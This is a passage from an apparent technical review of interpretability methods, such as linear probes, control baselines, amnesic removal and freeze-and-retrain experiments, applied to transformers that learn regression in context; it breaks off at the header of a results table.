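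The abrupt change at layer 10 is weaker evidence for a separate selection step than it looks, because the weights come from a softmax, which a linear probe can't compute. The network could compare the maps' past errors gradually over several layers, and the probe would detect nothing until the network converted the comparison into weights. Still, if the conjecture is roughly right, the upper layers in this task fit several linear models to prepared features and choose among them, rather than fitting only one.

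### The curves during training

Guo and colleagues fitted probes at three points early in one training run, which used a two-layer feature map and 10 features. After 2,000 steps, the probes could not recover the features at any layer. After 5,000 steps, the lower and upper layers had begun to differ. The probe errors kept falling up to 10,000 steps, but the pattern across layers stayed the same. The pattern therefore appeared within the first 2% of the full 300,000 training steps.

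The failure at 2,000 steps also makes it less likely that the probes later succeed merely because a wide network, even with random weights, computes many nonlinear functions of its input from which a probe might piece Φ* together. If that were enough, the probes should also have worked on the barely trained network. The probes improve as the training loss falls, as expected if the network learns the features because they help it to predict, but this correlation doesn't establish that one improvement depends on the other.

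### Probing the regression itself

Guo and colleagues' probes show when the ridge prediction becomes readable, but not how the network arrives at it. Three other studies, from 2022 and 2023, looked for intermediate steps. Their targets are easiest to compare in the formula for least squares without a penalty,

ŷ = mᵀS⁻¹x, with m = Σ yⱼxⱼ and S = Σ xⱼxⱼᵀ.

The vector m is the moment vector. In the squaring example from the first section, with features 1 and 4 in place of the inputs, m is 3·1 + 12·4 = 51 and S is 1² + 4² = 17. The new input has feature 9, so the prediction is 51·9/17 = 27. A network can first compute the fitted weight vector S⁻¹m (3 in the example) and then multiply it by x, or first compute the preconditioned input S⁻¹x (9/17 in the example) and then multiply it by m.

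**Moments and weights.** In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on linear regression without a feature map and probed them for the moment vector and the weight vector. Their main network had 16 layers. They fitted a separate probe for each combination of layer, target and number of examples. Each probe learned which positions to read, averaged the activations there, and passed the average through either a linear layer or a small network with one hidden layer.

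In a task with four-dimensional inputs, the moment vector became readable around layer 7 and the weight vector around layer 12. The probes mostly read from the label token of the latest example, or evenly from later label tokens once there were enough examples to determine the weights. For comparison, Akyürek and colleagues trained a transformer on a task whose weights never changed, so it had nothing to learn from the examples. Probes recovered the moments much less accurately from that network.

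So the network can carry out the regression in stages, summarising the examples before it has a fitted model. But for both targets, the small-network probes outperformed the linear ones, so the transformer stored these quantities at least partly in a nonlinear form. Guo and colleagues used only linear probes, so in their networks a quantity stored this way could be present several layers before a probe detects it. Akyürek and colleagues call their own probing evidence preliminary.

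*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that predict the next vector in a sequence, with each sequence generated by a new random matrix. The standard transformers had up to seven attention layers. After the first layer, a linear probe at token 50 could recover token 49 almost perfectly, but its error rose quickly for earlier tokens. When the network could observe only part of the system's state, so that one previous vector was no longer enough to predict the next, the probe could recover tokens 46 to 49. This suggests that the first layer gathers roughly as much of the past as the task requires.

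In systems with a fixed nonlinear feature map, the features became readable in early layers, and the pairing of consecutive tokens followed. Guo and colleagues found the same order.

von Oswald and colleagues then probed for the next vector and for the preconditioned input, with a small penalty added to S. Both became more readable with depth and with the number of earlier tokens. These networks therefore seem to rescale the input and improve the prediction at the same time. This fits the fading of features in Guo and colleagues' upper layers, since a fixed probe can't undo a rescaling that differs between sequences. A probe for S⁻¹Φ*(x) in those layers would distinguish this explanation from simple overwriting, but Guo and colleagues don't report one.

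The networks' behaviour also gives some support to the finding about pairing. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained networks a regression task in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. With n examples, a network that pairs every token with the next one would learn from n correct pairs, such as x₁ with y₁, and n − 1 false ones, such as y₁ with x₂. A least-squares fit to all these pairs gave an error curve similar to the network's, including an initial rise. This is evidence that the networks use the pairs the probes detect, which probing alone could not show.

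**Predictions from every layer.** In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a 12-layer network with 8 heads, 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. Their setup was much like Guo and colleagues' but had no feature map or noise. They froze the network and trained a new linear readout at each layer to predict the label. The predictions improved steadily with depth.

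They compared these predictions with those of two iterative solvers. Gradient descent removes a fixed share of the remaining error in each direction at every step. Iterative Newton instead improves an estimate M of S⁻¹:

M ← 2M − MSM.

In the squaring example, starting from M = 0.01, the product MS is 0.17, so the estimate is 83% short of the correct value. Each step squares this shortfall, which goes from 0.83 to 0.69, 0.47, 0.23, 0.05 and 0.003. The predictions are 4.6, 8.4, 14.2, 20.9, 25.6 and 26.9. The method starts slowly and then converges very fast. (The starting scale that Fu and colleagues print is exactly at the limit where the method fails, so anyone reproducing the comparison should use a smaller one.)

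For each layer, Fu and colleagues looked for the number of solver steps whose errors across the sequence were most similar to the layer's. From layer 3 to layer 9, each additional layer matched about three more Newton iterations, and the last few layers matched least squares. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially with depth. The result held when the inputs varied 100 times as much in half of the directions as in the other half, with new directions for every sequence. On these inputs, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still matched roughly 21 Newton iterations.

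The match doesn't identify the algorithm, because BFGS, another fast solver, also kept pace with the layers. Fu and colleagues claim only that the network implements some approximate second-order method, meaning one that corrects for curvature. Their construction uses one layer per Newton iteration and eight more for preparation and readout, so 21 iterations would take 29 layers, while the trained network has 12.

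They also note a later result from *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) that a variant of gradient descent can reach the same speed by approximating the inverse implicitly. That paper offers the result as a plausible explanation for the Newton-like behaviour. GD++ similarly corrects for curvature without computing an inverse. The original title of Fu and colleagues' paper said that transformers learn "higher-order optimization methods". The revised title refers only to convergence rates, which is closer to what the comparison measures.

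A gradual improvement like the one in Guo and colleagues' prediction curve is therefore normal even in a network with no feature map to compute. The improvement doesn't show which solver the network runs, or that the features were complete when the solver started.

### From a curve to a split layer

These results are mainly evidence about the order claim. The run with the four-layer feature map supports it well, and the other runs are at least compatible with it. The probe results can't establish the other three claims, because a probe doesn't show whether later layers use the features, what else those layers take from the activations, or how they would handle features from another source.

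Even for the order claim, the result can depend on what counts as readable. Suppose the feature errors after layers 1 to 6 were 0.30, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.10, and the prediction errors were 1.00, 0.97, 0.90, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.40. The features are most readable after layer 4, so one experimenter might split the network there. Another might accept any feature error below 0.1 and split after layer 3. But the prediction error starts to fall in layer 2 and is down by a quarter after layer 4. When the errors change this gradually, there is no point where one job stops and the other starts.

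An average over features also hides whether the network computes them one group at a time or all together. If a network completed 20 features in five groups of four, one group per layer, the average error could fall to zero in equal steps. A network that improved all 20 features together could produce the same curve. In the first network, the regression could start on the finished groups before the others were ready, as in Sun and colleagues' construction. Plotting a separate curve for each feature would distinguish these cases with almost no extra computation.

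The prediction curve also doesn't show when learning begins, because the fitted weights can improve before a probe can read the prediction, as in the construction of Theorem 1. A trained network could start summing the products of labels and partly computed features before layer 5, while a probe for the prediction might detect nothing until layer 7. One could test for this by adapting Akyürek and colleagues' approach to probe for the moment vector of the features, Σ yⱼΦ*(xⱼ), or for the same sum computed with approximate features.

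The choice of which token to probe also matters. For their transplant experiment, Guo and colleagues split a network with a three-layer feature map after layer 4, where the features are most readable at the x-tokens. In the runs they report, the features reached the label tokens only at layers 5 to 6. If this network did the same, the transplanted layers, 5 to 12, both pair the features with labels and perform the regression.

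## Control experiments for probes

A low probe error shows that a linear formula can recover a quantity from a layer's activations, but not that the earlier layers computed the quantity or that the later layers use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false positives in interpretability research, lists four common failures, one of which is to measure what a formula can decode and then make a claim about what the network computes. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. In-context regression is unusually well suited to ruling out such errors because the experimenter knows Φ* exactly and can generate as much data as needed.

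### Features that the raw input already predicts

The layer-0 baseline matters because the raw input alone already predicts much of each feature. The arithmetic is simplest for an ordinary ReLU with a standard normal input z, whose output r = max(z, 0) has a linear part and a V-shaped part:

r = z/2 + |z|/2.

The mean square of r is 1/2. Since z and |z| are uncorrelated, the linear part accounts for 1/4, or half the total, and a probe without a constant leaves the other half unexplained. A constant can match the mean of |z|/2, which is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. This explains a further 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159 and leaves 0.091, or 18% of the total, much as for the leaky ReLU.

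The constant matters even more for the two-layer map in Guo and colleagues' base setting. A rough calculation gives an error of about 0.69 without a constant and 0.20 with one, assuming that the inputs to the second layer's units are normally distributed and ignoring the final rescaling to length one.

The layer-0 baseline lacks a constant that hidden layers can supply. This difference alone could lower the probe error from 0.69 at layer 0 to 0.20 at layer 1, even if the network had not yet computed any nonlinear features. Only an error clearly below 0.20 would be evidence that it had.

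The simplest correction is to fit a constant at every layer, including layer 0, and to divide the error by the target's variance instead of its mean square. This raises the unexplained share for the single ReLU from 18% to 27%. A stricter option is to find the best linear fit to each feature from x, subtract that fit, and probe only for the remainder. For the ReLU, the remainder is |z|/2 − 0.40. No linear function of the input can predict it, so the error at layer 0 is exactly 1, and an error below 1 at a later layer is evidence of nonlinear computation.

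With language models, nobody can specify exactly what the input alone reveals about a property, so researchers use a classifier trained on surface features as the baseline. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has seen benchmark questions in training, requires this classifier to be as strong as possible. Such a baseline can be hard to beat. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared its probes with a classifier that used only the words of the text, and the probes did not always do better across models and layers.

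### Probes that do the computing themselves

Φ*(x) is a function of x, so a flexible enough probe could learn to compute it from the raw input, even if the network had not. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They probed ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, for the part of speech of each word. As a control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

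A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored about the same on the real tags (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy, which is a problem for the order claim. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes word identity easier to read, which helps a probe to memorise. When two transformer layers have similar probe errors, a lower error alone is weak evidence that a layer represents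 the features better.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapts the idea to regression. It shuffles the targets, refits the probe, repeats this ten times and reports

1 − (probe error / average control error).

This control would detect little in an in-context regression study. Guo and colleagues fit 256 coefficients to more than 94,000 activation vectors, so a probe can't memorise shuffled targets. It would learn only a constant, with an error of about 0.51 for the two-layer map. A probe with an error of 0.10 would score 0.80, but the raw input with a constant would already score about 0.61. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That may be true, but the raw input also encodes much of Φ*.

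A better control would be a decoy feature map with the same architecture as Φ* but different random weights. It would be a fixed function of x that is just as hard to compute, but computing it would not have helped the network during training. If the probe recovered the decoy as accurately as Φ*, its low error on Φ* would be no evidence of learning. The network that Guo and colleagues trained on three feature maps comes close to providing this control. When noise was low, a linear probe recovered the features of the two maps not in use no more accurately from the last layer than from the raw input. A linear probe on 256 activations evidently can't recover every three-layer map.

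*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks in general, that a network's activations can't help with random labels and any success must therefore come from the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The objection matters less for a decoy map, because its purpose is to subtract whatever help the activations would give with any map of that kind.

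Position in the sequence can also help a probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching a given hidden state into a model would succeed. Early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. As a control, the study shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, and all 50 of its main probes still beat the control. Some regression targets have the same problem. One is the table S, the sum of Φ*(xⱼ)Φ*(xⱼ)ᵀ over the earlier examples. Because the features have length one, the diagonal of S always adds up to the number of earlier examples, so a probe that detected only the position would get that total right.

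### Untrained networks and nonlinear probes

Layers with random weights also compute nonlinear functions of their input, and some of these may be useful to a probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. A simple probe on an untrained BERT with random weights predicted whether a film review was positive better than chance. When the paper used the randomised network as the baseline for probing, some apparent discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects shrank substantially.

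The paper also suggests less drastic baselines. Reinitialising a single block of a trained network shows what that block contributes. If an experimenter randomised layer 3 and the probe error after it barely changed, the features were probably already there after layer 2. Partly trained checkpoints show when the information appeared. Guo and colleagues probed one such checkpoint after 2,000 steps and could not recover the features from any layer, but this baseline covers only one run. Probing an untrained copy of every network would take almost no compute.

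All of this favours linear probes, which can do little computing of their own. But a linear probe misses anything that the network stores in a nonlinear form. Akyürek and colleagues' probe for the moment vector, the sum of yⱼxⱼ over the examples, is a reasonable compromise. It first takes a weighted average of the activations over positions, then applies a small nonlinear network. On the raw tokens, where inputs and labels are separate, the average contains a sum of inputs and a sum of labels. With more than one example, these don't determine the sum of the products, so the probe can't compute its target from the input. As expected, it did badly at the input layer and well at higher layers.

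Such a restriction would not help with Φ*(x) itself, because each token's x contains everything needed to compute it. A nonlinear probe for Φ* is therefore informative only when compared with the same probe applied to the raw input and the same probe trained to predict a decoy map.

### Features that no later layer uses

Even if a probe passes all these tests and the network has computed Φ*, the network's prediction might not depend on the computed values. Two small networks for the squaring task from the first section, where each label is a multiple of x², show how this can happen. For simplicity, we assume that their layers multiply numbers exactly.

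In both networks, each input token starts with x in its first coordinate. Layer 1 writes x² into the second coordinate, and layer 2 copies both coordinates to the label token that follows. Layer 3 then writes the prediction after one gradient step from a weight of 0, with a step size of 0.1.

For the sequence 1, 3, 2, 12, 3, layer 3 of the first network uses the squares. It computes the weight 0.1 · (3·1 + 12·4)/2 = 2.55 and multiplies it by 9, which gives 22.95. Layer 3 of the second network ignores the squares. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input, squares the product, and uses the results to weight the labels:

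0.1 · (3·(1·3)² + 12·(2·3)²)/2 = 22.95.

The two networks give the same answer for every sequence, because (xⱼx)² = xⱼ²x². They also have the same activations at every layer, so no probe can distinguish them, however good its controls, but an intervention can. If an experimenter changes the new input's second coordinate from 9 to 16, the first network's prediction rises to 40.8 while the second's stays at 22.95, which shows that the use claim is true only of the first.

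Trained networks retain information they have no use for. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these networks still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where chance was 50%. A probe on the same kind of network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data reached 82.9%.

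Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the full, mixed-tense data but started from random word vectors, its accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Guo and colleagues trained their transformers from scratch on a single task, which is the only possible source of Φ*, so those transformers are less likely to contain an unused copy of Φ* than Ravichander's networks are to contain an unused record of tense. One could check this by training a transformer on linear regression over the raw inputs, which doesn't require Φ*, and then probing it for Φ*.

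### Removing a feature to see whether it matters

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed the information a probe had found in BERT's activations to test whether the model used it. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the activations, projected out the directions it relied on, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. Because removing any directions might lower accuracy, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

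Removing information about coarse parts of speech from BERT's last layer reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 89.7%, so BERT evidently uses this information. Removing information about where phrases start barely changed accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after), although a probe had detected phrase starts with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Across the six properties in the study, the probe's accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal.

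Removing information with this method can also damage other information. To remove the grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 directions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions also reduced it, to 12.3%. When they gave the correct grammatical labels back to the network and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure must have removed more than the labels.

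A removal can also do too little, because it deletes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers may rebuild the feature. After Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. If the final prediction is unchanged after a removal, it may not depend on the feature, or later layers may have rebuilt the feature.

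In-context regression requires removing much less of the activations. Projecting out 20 of the 256 directions, those in which the activations covary with the 20 features, makes the features linearly unpredictable. But the features also correlate with the raw input x, so this projection would distort any copy of x in the activations. If the upper layers used x for something else, the effect of distorting it would look like an effect of losing Φ*. Projecting out the nonlinear remainder of the features, described above as a probing target, avoids this problem. The remainder is uncorrelated with x, so if x and the features occupy separate coordinates, this projection deletes the features and leaves x intact.

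The directions have to come from the activations' covariance with the target rather than the probe's coefficients, which can point elsewhere. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) gives an example from a study of medical errors by language models. Probes and vectors built from contrasts between groups of activations classified the errors about equally well (51.2% and 51.5%), but their directions differed clearly. Good decoding therefore doesn't show which directions an intervention should act on. Patching the whole activation, which means replacing it with one from another input, avoids choosing directions but doesn't isolate the features.

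### When the error rises again

The feature error of Guo and colleagues' networks rises in the upper layers, but this may not mean that the networks discard the features after using them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns against this kind of inference and cites a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones.

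Each layer has its own probe, so a fixed rotation or rescaling of the features would not raise the error, but a change that varies between sequences would. Suppose an upper layer multiplies all the features by 0.5 in half of the sequences and by 1.5 in the others. The best single probe multiplies the activations by 0.8 and has a normalised error of 0.2, even though every feature is still there. If the factors were 1 and −1 instead, the error would be 1.

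A direct test is to hold a sequence's examples fixed, replace the final input with several thousand different ones, and fit a separate probe for that sequence alone. Any rescaling that depends only on the examples, including the one in von Oswald and colleagues' GD++, is then constant, so the probe can undo it. If the error stays low in the upper layers, the network has re-encoded the features. If the error rises as before, the network has either discarded the features or stored them nonlinearly, and a small nonlinear probe with a decoy map as its control could help distinguish these cases.

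How far the error rises also matters. In the network with three feature maps and low noise, the error for the unused maps returned to the level of the raw input, not to 1. The last layer had probably lost the features, but x could still be read from it. If so, the upper layers of that network had access to more than feature-label pairs, and the interface claim would need a separate test.

### A minimal set of controls

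An in-context regression study that relies on probes should include at least the following five controls. The first four concern the order claim, and the fifth concerns the use claim.

1. Fit a constant at every layer, layer 0 included, and report the error for the nonlinear remainder of the features as well as for the features themselves.
2. Run the same probes on an untrained copy of the network, and run probes for a decoy map on the trained one. The error for Φ* should be well below both.
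3. Repeat the whole procedure on several independently trained networks, and report the errors separately for early and late positions.
4. Where the feature error rises again, fit probes with the examples held fixed before concluding that the features are gone.
5. Remove the nonlinear remainder at the proposed split layer, compare the damage with that from removing equally many random directions, and probe the later layers to see whether they rebuild it.

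Guo and colleagues report a layer-0 baseline, results from three early checkpoints of one training run, and separate errors for early and late positions for one network. Most of the remaining controls require only new probes on the existing transformers.

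## Freezing the lower layers and retraining the upper ones

A linear probe may miss information that the later layers of a transformer could easily use, because those layers can also compare tokens and apply nonlinear functions. A freeze-and-retrain experiment replaces the probe with new transformer layers. The experimenter trains the whole network, freezes layers 1 to k, resets the remaining layers to random weights and retrains only those. Repeating this for each k gives a curve of final error against k.

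When k = 0, no layers are frozen and the experiment is ordinary training. When k = 12 in the 12-layer network of Guo and colleagues, only the linear readout is new, so the experiment amounts to a linear probe for the label. The curve between these extremes shows how many layers one can freeze before new layers fail to reach the original error.

### Image networks and fragile co-adaptation

The design comes from work on image classifiers. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured how useful each layer's features are beyond the task they were trained on. They randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each. Then they copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, added new upper layers and trained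 those on B. If the combined network was as accurate as one trained on B from the start, the copied features were general enough for B.

They also ran a self-transfer control, in which they copied the lower layers from the B network and trained new upper layers on B again. The task and data were unchanged, and restoring the deleted upper weights would still give the original accuracy of 62.5%, so retraining should recover it. It did for n = 1 and n = 2. Accuracy was lower for n = 3 to 6, most clearly at 4 and 5, and was nearly back to normal by layers 6 and 7.

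The frozen layers must contain all the necessary information, because a solution with the original accuracy exists in every case. Training failed to find that solution again. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to fragile co-adaptation, in which layers that train together come to depend on details of each other that the upper layers can't relearn on their own. Letting the copied layers train as well eliminated the drop in accuracy.

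The first two layers transferred from A to B almost perfectly, layer 3 with a slight loss, and layers 4 to 7 with a larger one. Co-adaptation accounted for most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, and specialised features for most of it at layers 6 and 7. Without the self-transfer runs as a control, the drop at layer 4 would have looked like evidence that its features were specific to A.

The drop in accuracy also depended on how different the two tasks were. When one half held man-made objects and the other natural ones, accuracy at the last split fell by 25 points, compared with 8 points for random halves. Each network took about nine and a half days to train on one graphics processor, so there were few repeats per layer.

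*Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018) restates the protocol and includes a check on the procedure. If all layers are free to train on the original task, the network should match the original's performance. If it doesn't, the training set-up is probably at fault.

### Resetting layers of BERT without freezing any

In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) applied a variant of this method to the 12-layer BERT. They reset every layer after layer k, then trained the whole network on a new task, with nothing frozen. The three tasks were classifying the sentiment of a sentence from a film review, deciding whether a passage answers a question, and deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. They used 500, 5,000 or 50,000 training examples, but the grammar task didn't have enough data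 for the largest size.

On all three tasks, linear probes on the first six layers performed close to chance. Yet keeping those layers and resetting the others gave much better results than resetting everything, at least with plenty of training data. With only 500 examples, the accuracy curves were much closer to the probe curves. So a layer can be a good starting point for training even if a probe recovers almost nothing from it, and how useful it looks depends on the amount of training data.

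Tamkin and colleagues also shuffled BERT's layers before training on 5,000 examples. On average, the shuffled networks did little better than randomly initialised ones. The layers are therefore useful mainly in combination, which fits with co-adaptation. However, this experiment doesn't separate the upper layers' dependence on the lower ones from the lower layers' dependence on the upper ones.

Retraining all the weights measures whether the old weights help training, rather than what a layer's output contains. It would reveal very little on Guo and colleagues' task, because the experimenter can generate unlimited new sequences. With that much data, a network that is free to change every layer could learn the task again from scratch, which freezing prevents.

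### Three tasks for the same frozen layers

Guo and colleagues report probes and a transplant, but no freeze-and-retrain experiment. We can still work out what one should find under each account of the layers, both for the original task and for new ones.

The squaring task makes the alternatives concrete. Suppose that the frozen layers turn each example into the pair x² and y. The experimenter can then train new upper layers on any of these tasks:

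- **The same task.** The label is still an unknown multiple of x².
- **A new rule over the same feature.** The label is x² plus an unknown constant. In the sequence 1, 6, 2, 9, 3, the constant is 5 and the missing label is 14.
- **A new feature map.** The label is an unknown multiple of x³. In the sequence 1, 3, 2, 24, 3, the missing label is 81.

The squares are enough for the first two tasks but not for the third, because 2 and −2 have the same square but opposite cubes. If positive and negative inputs are equally common, the best prediction from squares alone is 0. But if the frozen layers also preserve the raw x, the new layers can compute cubes from it and learn the task without using the squares. The third task therefore tests whether the lower layers have discarded the raw input.

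A suitable new rule for Guo and colleagues' networks would be to draw weight vectors w with only three nonzero entries. Ridge regression would then no longer be the best method, so the new layers would have to learn a different procedure, but they would not need new features.

The new feature map needs more care, because in the base setting neither success nor failure on a map of the same kind as Φ* would show clearly whether the raw input x had survived the lower layers. Φ* has 20 inputs and 20 outputs, and its square orthogonal matrices and leaky ReLU are invertible, so the features determine x except for its length, which the final rescaling removes. The new map doesn't depend on that length either, so even if the lower layers had erased x, their features would in principle contain everything the new map requires. Extracting it would be difficult, because undoing a leaky ReLU means multiplying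 negative values by 100, once for every layer of Φ*.

This problem goes away with five features instead of 20. Φ* depends on only five directions of the 20-dimensional input, and a new random map depends on its own five. On average, the old directions account for a quarter of the variance along a new one. If the new layers came close to the ridge error for the new map, the frozen activations would have to contain much more information about x than the old features do.

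The table below gives the predictions for a split layer just after the point where the network would have paired features with labels if features come first. The new stack consists of ordinary transformer layers and is as deep as the old one. The predictions are the same for plain gradient descent and the GD++ of von Oswald and colleagues, because the two differ only in the layers that the experimenter deletes.

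| Account | Same task | New rule over the same Φ* | New Φ* with five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features first, raw input erased, as in the construction of Guo and colleagues | The original error returns. | The error approaches the optimum if the new layers can carry out the new rule. | The error stays far above the optimum. |
| Features first, raw input kept | The original error returns. | The error approaches the optimum if the new layers can carry out the new rule. | The error is about the same as for new layers trained alone on the raw tokens. |
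| Features built between learning steps, as in the construction of Sun and colleagues | The original error returns. | The error is probably higher, because the new layers must add missing features and undo a partial fit to the old rule. | The error is at best about the same as for new layers trained alone. |

The first column can't separate the accounts, but it measures co-adaptation. If the error doesn't return to its original level, co-adaptation will also affect the other two columns, so the experimenter should compare them with the self-transfer result instead of the original network.

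The original task becomes informative if the new layers use linear attention and have no feed-forward blocks or normalisation. Sun and colleagues proved that such a stack can do no better on the raw inputs than the best linear predictor. If it came close to the ridge error when placed after four frozen layers, those layers must have supplied the nonlinear features.

One could also vary how much of Φ* changes, much as Yosinski and colleagues compared similar and dissimilar halves of ImageNet. For a three-layer Φ*, the experimenter could keep the first two weight matrices and replace only the third. If the transformer computes Φ* one layer at a time, then at some k the frozen activations should be a good basis for the partly changed map but not for an entirely new one. The partly changed map's advantage should shrink at higher k, unless the network preserves its intermediate results.

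### Success doesn't identify the original upper layers

If retraining succeeds, the frozen layers' output is enough for some set of upper layers to perform the task. The result can't show how the original upper layers worked, because the experimenter deleted them before the test.

The two squaring networks from the previous section are an exact example of this. Freezing layers 1 and 2 and retraining layer 3 is the same experiment in both networks, because the frozen activations, the task and the new layer are identical, so their range of outcomes is the same. Yet the use claim holds only for the original network that used the squares in its activations.

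Success is also easy to achieve when k is small. With k = 1, retraining would succeed even if the frozen layer merely passed on the raw tokens, since the 11 new layers could do nearly everything themselves. An unchanged error curve therefore doesn't establish that the frozen layers helped, as they must have if the work is divided between layers.

Even where the new layers did help, retraining them on the full activations leaves the interface claim open, because they might use the raw input or a partial fit as well as the feature-label pairs. Testing the claim would require removing that other information from the activations before retraining, then checking that the error still returned to its original level. This would show only what the new layers need, so a separate intervention would have to test the original layers.

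### Controls for depth, random layers and training time

The new upper stack usually gets shorter as k increases, so an error that rises after layer 8 might mean that the frozen layers have discarded information, or just that four new layers are too few. Attaching the same number of new layers at every k, say six, removes this ambiguity.

The experimenter should also train the new upper stack on the raw tokens, without any frozen layers. Suppose that networks with 4, 6 and 8 layers trained this way have errors 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02 above the ridge predictor's. If four new layers behind four frozen ones also reach 0.02, the frozen layers are worth about four trained layers. If they reach only 0.08, the frozen layers are worth about two. Expressing the benefit in layers makes the tasks easier to compare. If the frozen layers are worth four on the original task and on a new rule, but none on a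 new Φ*, they have probably specialised in computing the old features.

**Frozen random layers.** Yosinski and colleagues also froze lower layers with random weights. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two such layers, and with three or more it was close to chance. They note that training failed to converge with three random layers, and that other settings might work better. In a transformer, random layers should do much less harm. With the usual small initial weights, each layer adds little to the residual stream, so the raw tokens pass through largely intact. Beating chance is therefore a very low bar for trained frozen layers in a transformer. They should beat random ones at the same k and with the same new stack. (Random networks with trained inputs raise a separate problem, which matters for transplants.)

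**Equal training.** New upper layers that receive a tenth of the original training may perform worse simply because they trained less. Extra training can also inflate results. When Yosinski and colleagues let the layers copied from A continue to train on B, the networks were 1.6 points more accurate on average than those trained only on B. They had trained for twice as many steps in total, but so had the self-transfer networks, which showed almost none of this gain, so training time could not explain it.

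**The reversed freeze.** If training a few layers works better than training all of them, the reason might be the layers' position or the smaller number of trainable parameters. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) separated these explanations in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, a study of language models' self-reports. They trained the 40-layer model Qwen3-14B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden weights on five attributes, such as the price and noise level of a washing machine. They then asked the model in a separate prompt how heavily it had weighted each attribute, and compared its answers with the weights implied by its choices.

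Atkinson and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a model's frozen weights. With adapters on all 40 layers, the model's reports did not match its choices. With adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports were markedly more accurate. To check that this wasn't just an effect of having fewer trainable weights, they froze the earlier layers and trained the same number of adapter weights on the last 10, 15 or 20 layers. The match between reports and choices was then close to zero, so the position of the trainable layers mattered.

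These experiments used one fixed random seed and didn't reset any layers. The model also learned the preferences by training its adapters, not from examples in its input, so the results aren't direct evidence about in-context learning. But the same control would be easy to run on a 12-layer regression network, where one could freeze the first six layers and retrain the last six, then do the reverse. The transplant experiment is also based on freezing the upper layers and retraining what comes before them.

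### Tuning early or late layers of an in-context learner

The closest experiment on in-context learning in a language model tunes existing layers instead of resetting them. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model first encodes which task the examples illustrate and then applies a procedure suited to that task. If the earlier layers do the encoding, tuning them should improve performance more than tuning the later ones.

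They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 32 layers, using two families of tasks. In one, the model must output the first word of a certain type in a sentence, such as the first noun. In the other, it must combine two five-digit binary numbers with a logical operation, such as AND or XOR. The prompt never names the word type or the operation, so the model has to infer it from four examples.

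Han and colleagues measured the encoding by taking the activation just before the answer and finding its ten nearest neighbours among activations from other prompts. Task decodability is the share of cases in which most of these neighbours come from the correct task. They measured it at layer 15 for word types and layer 13 for binary numbers, where it was highest. They then trained low-rank adapters in either the first ten layers or the last ten, using 10,000 examples per family. In a further test, they left the model unchanged but named the task in the prompt.

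| Condition in Han and colleagues | Word types: decodability | Word types: accuracy | Binary numbers: decodability | Binary numbers: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
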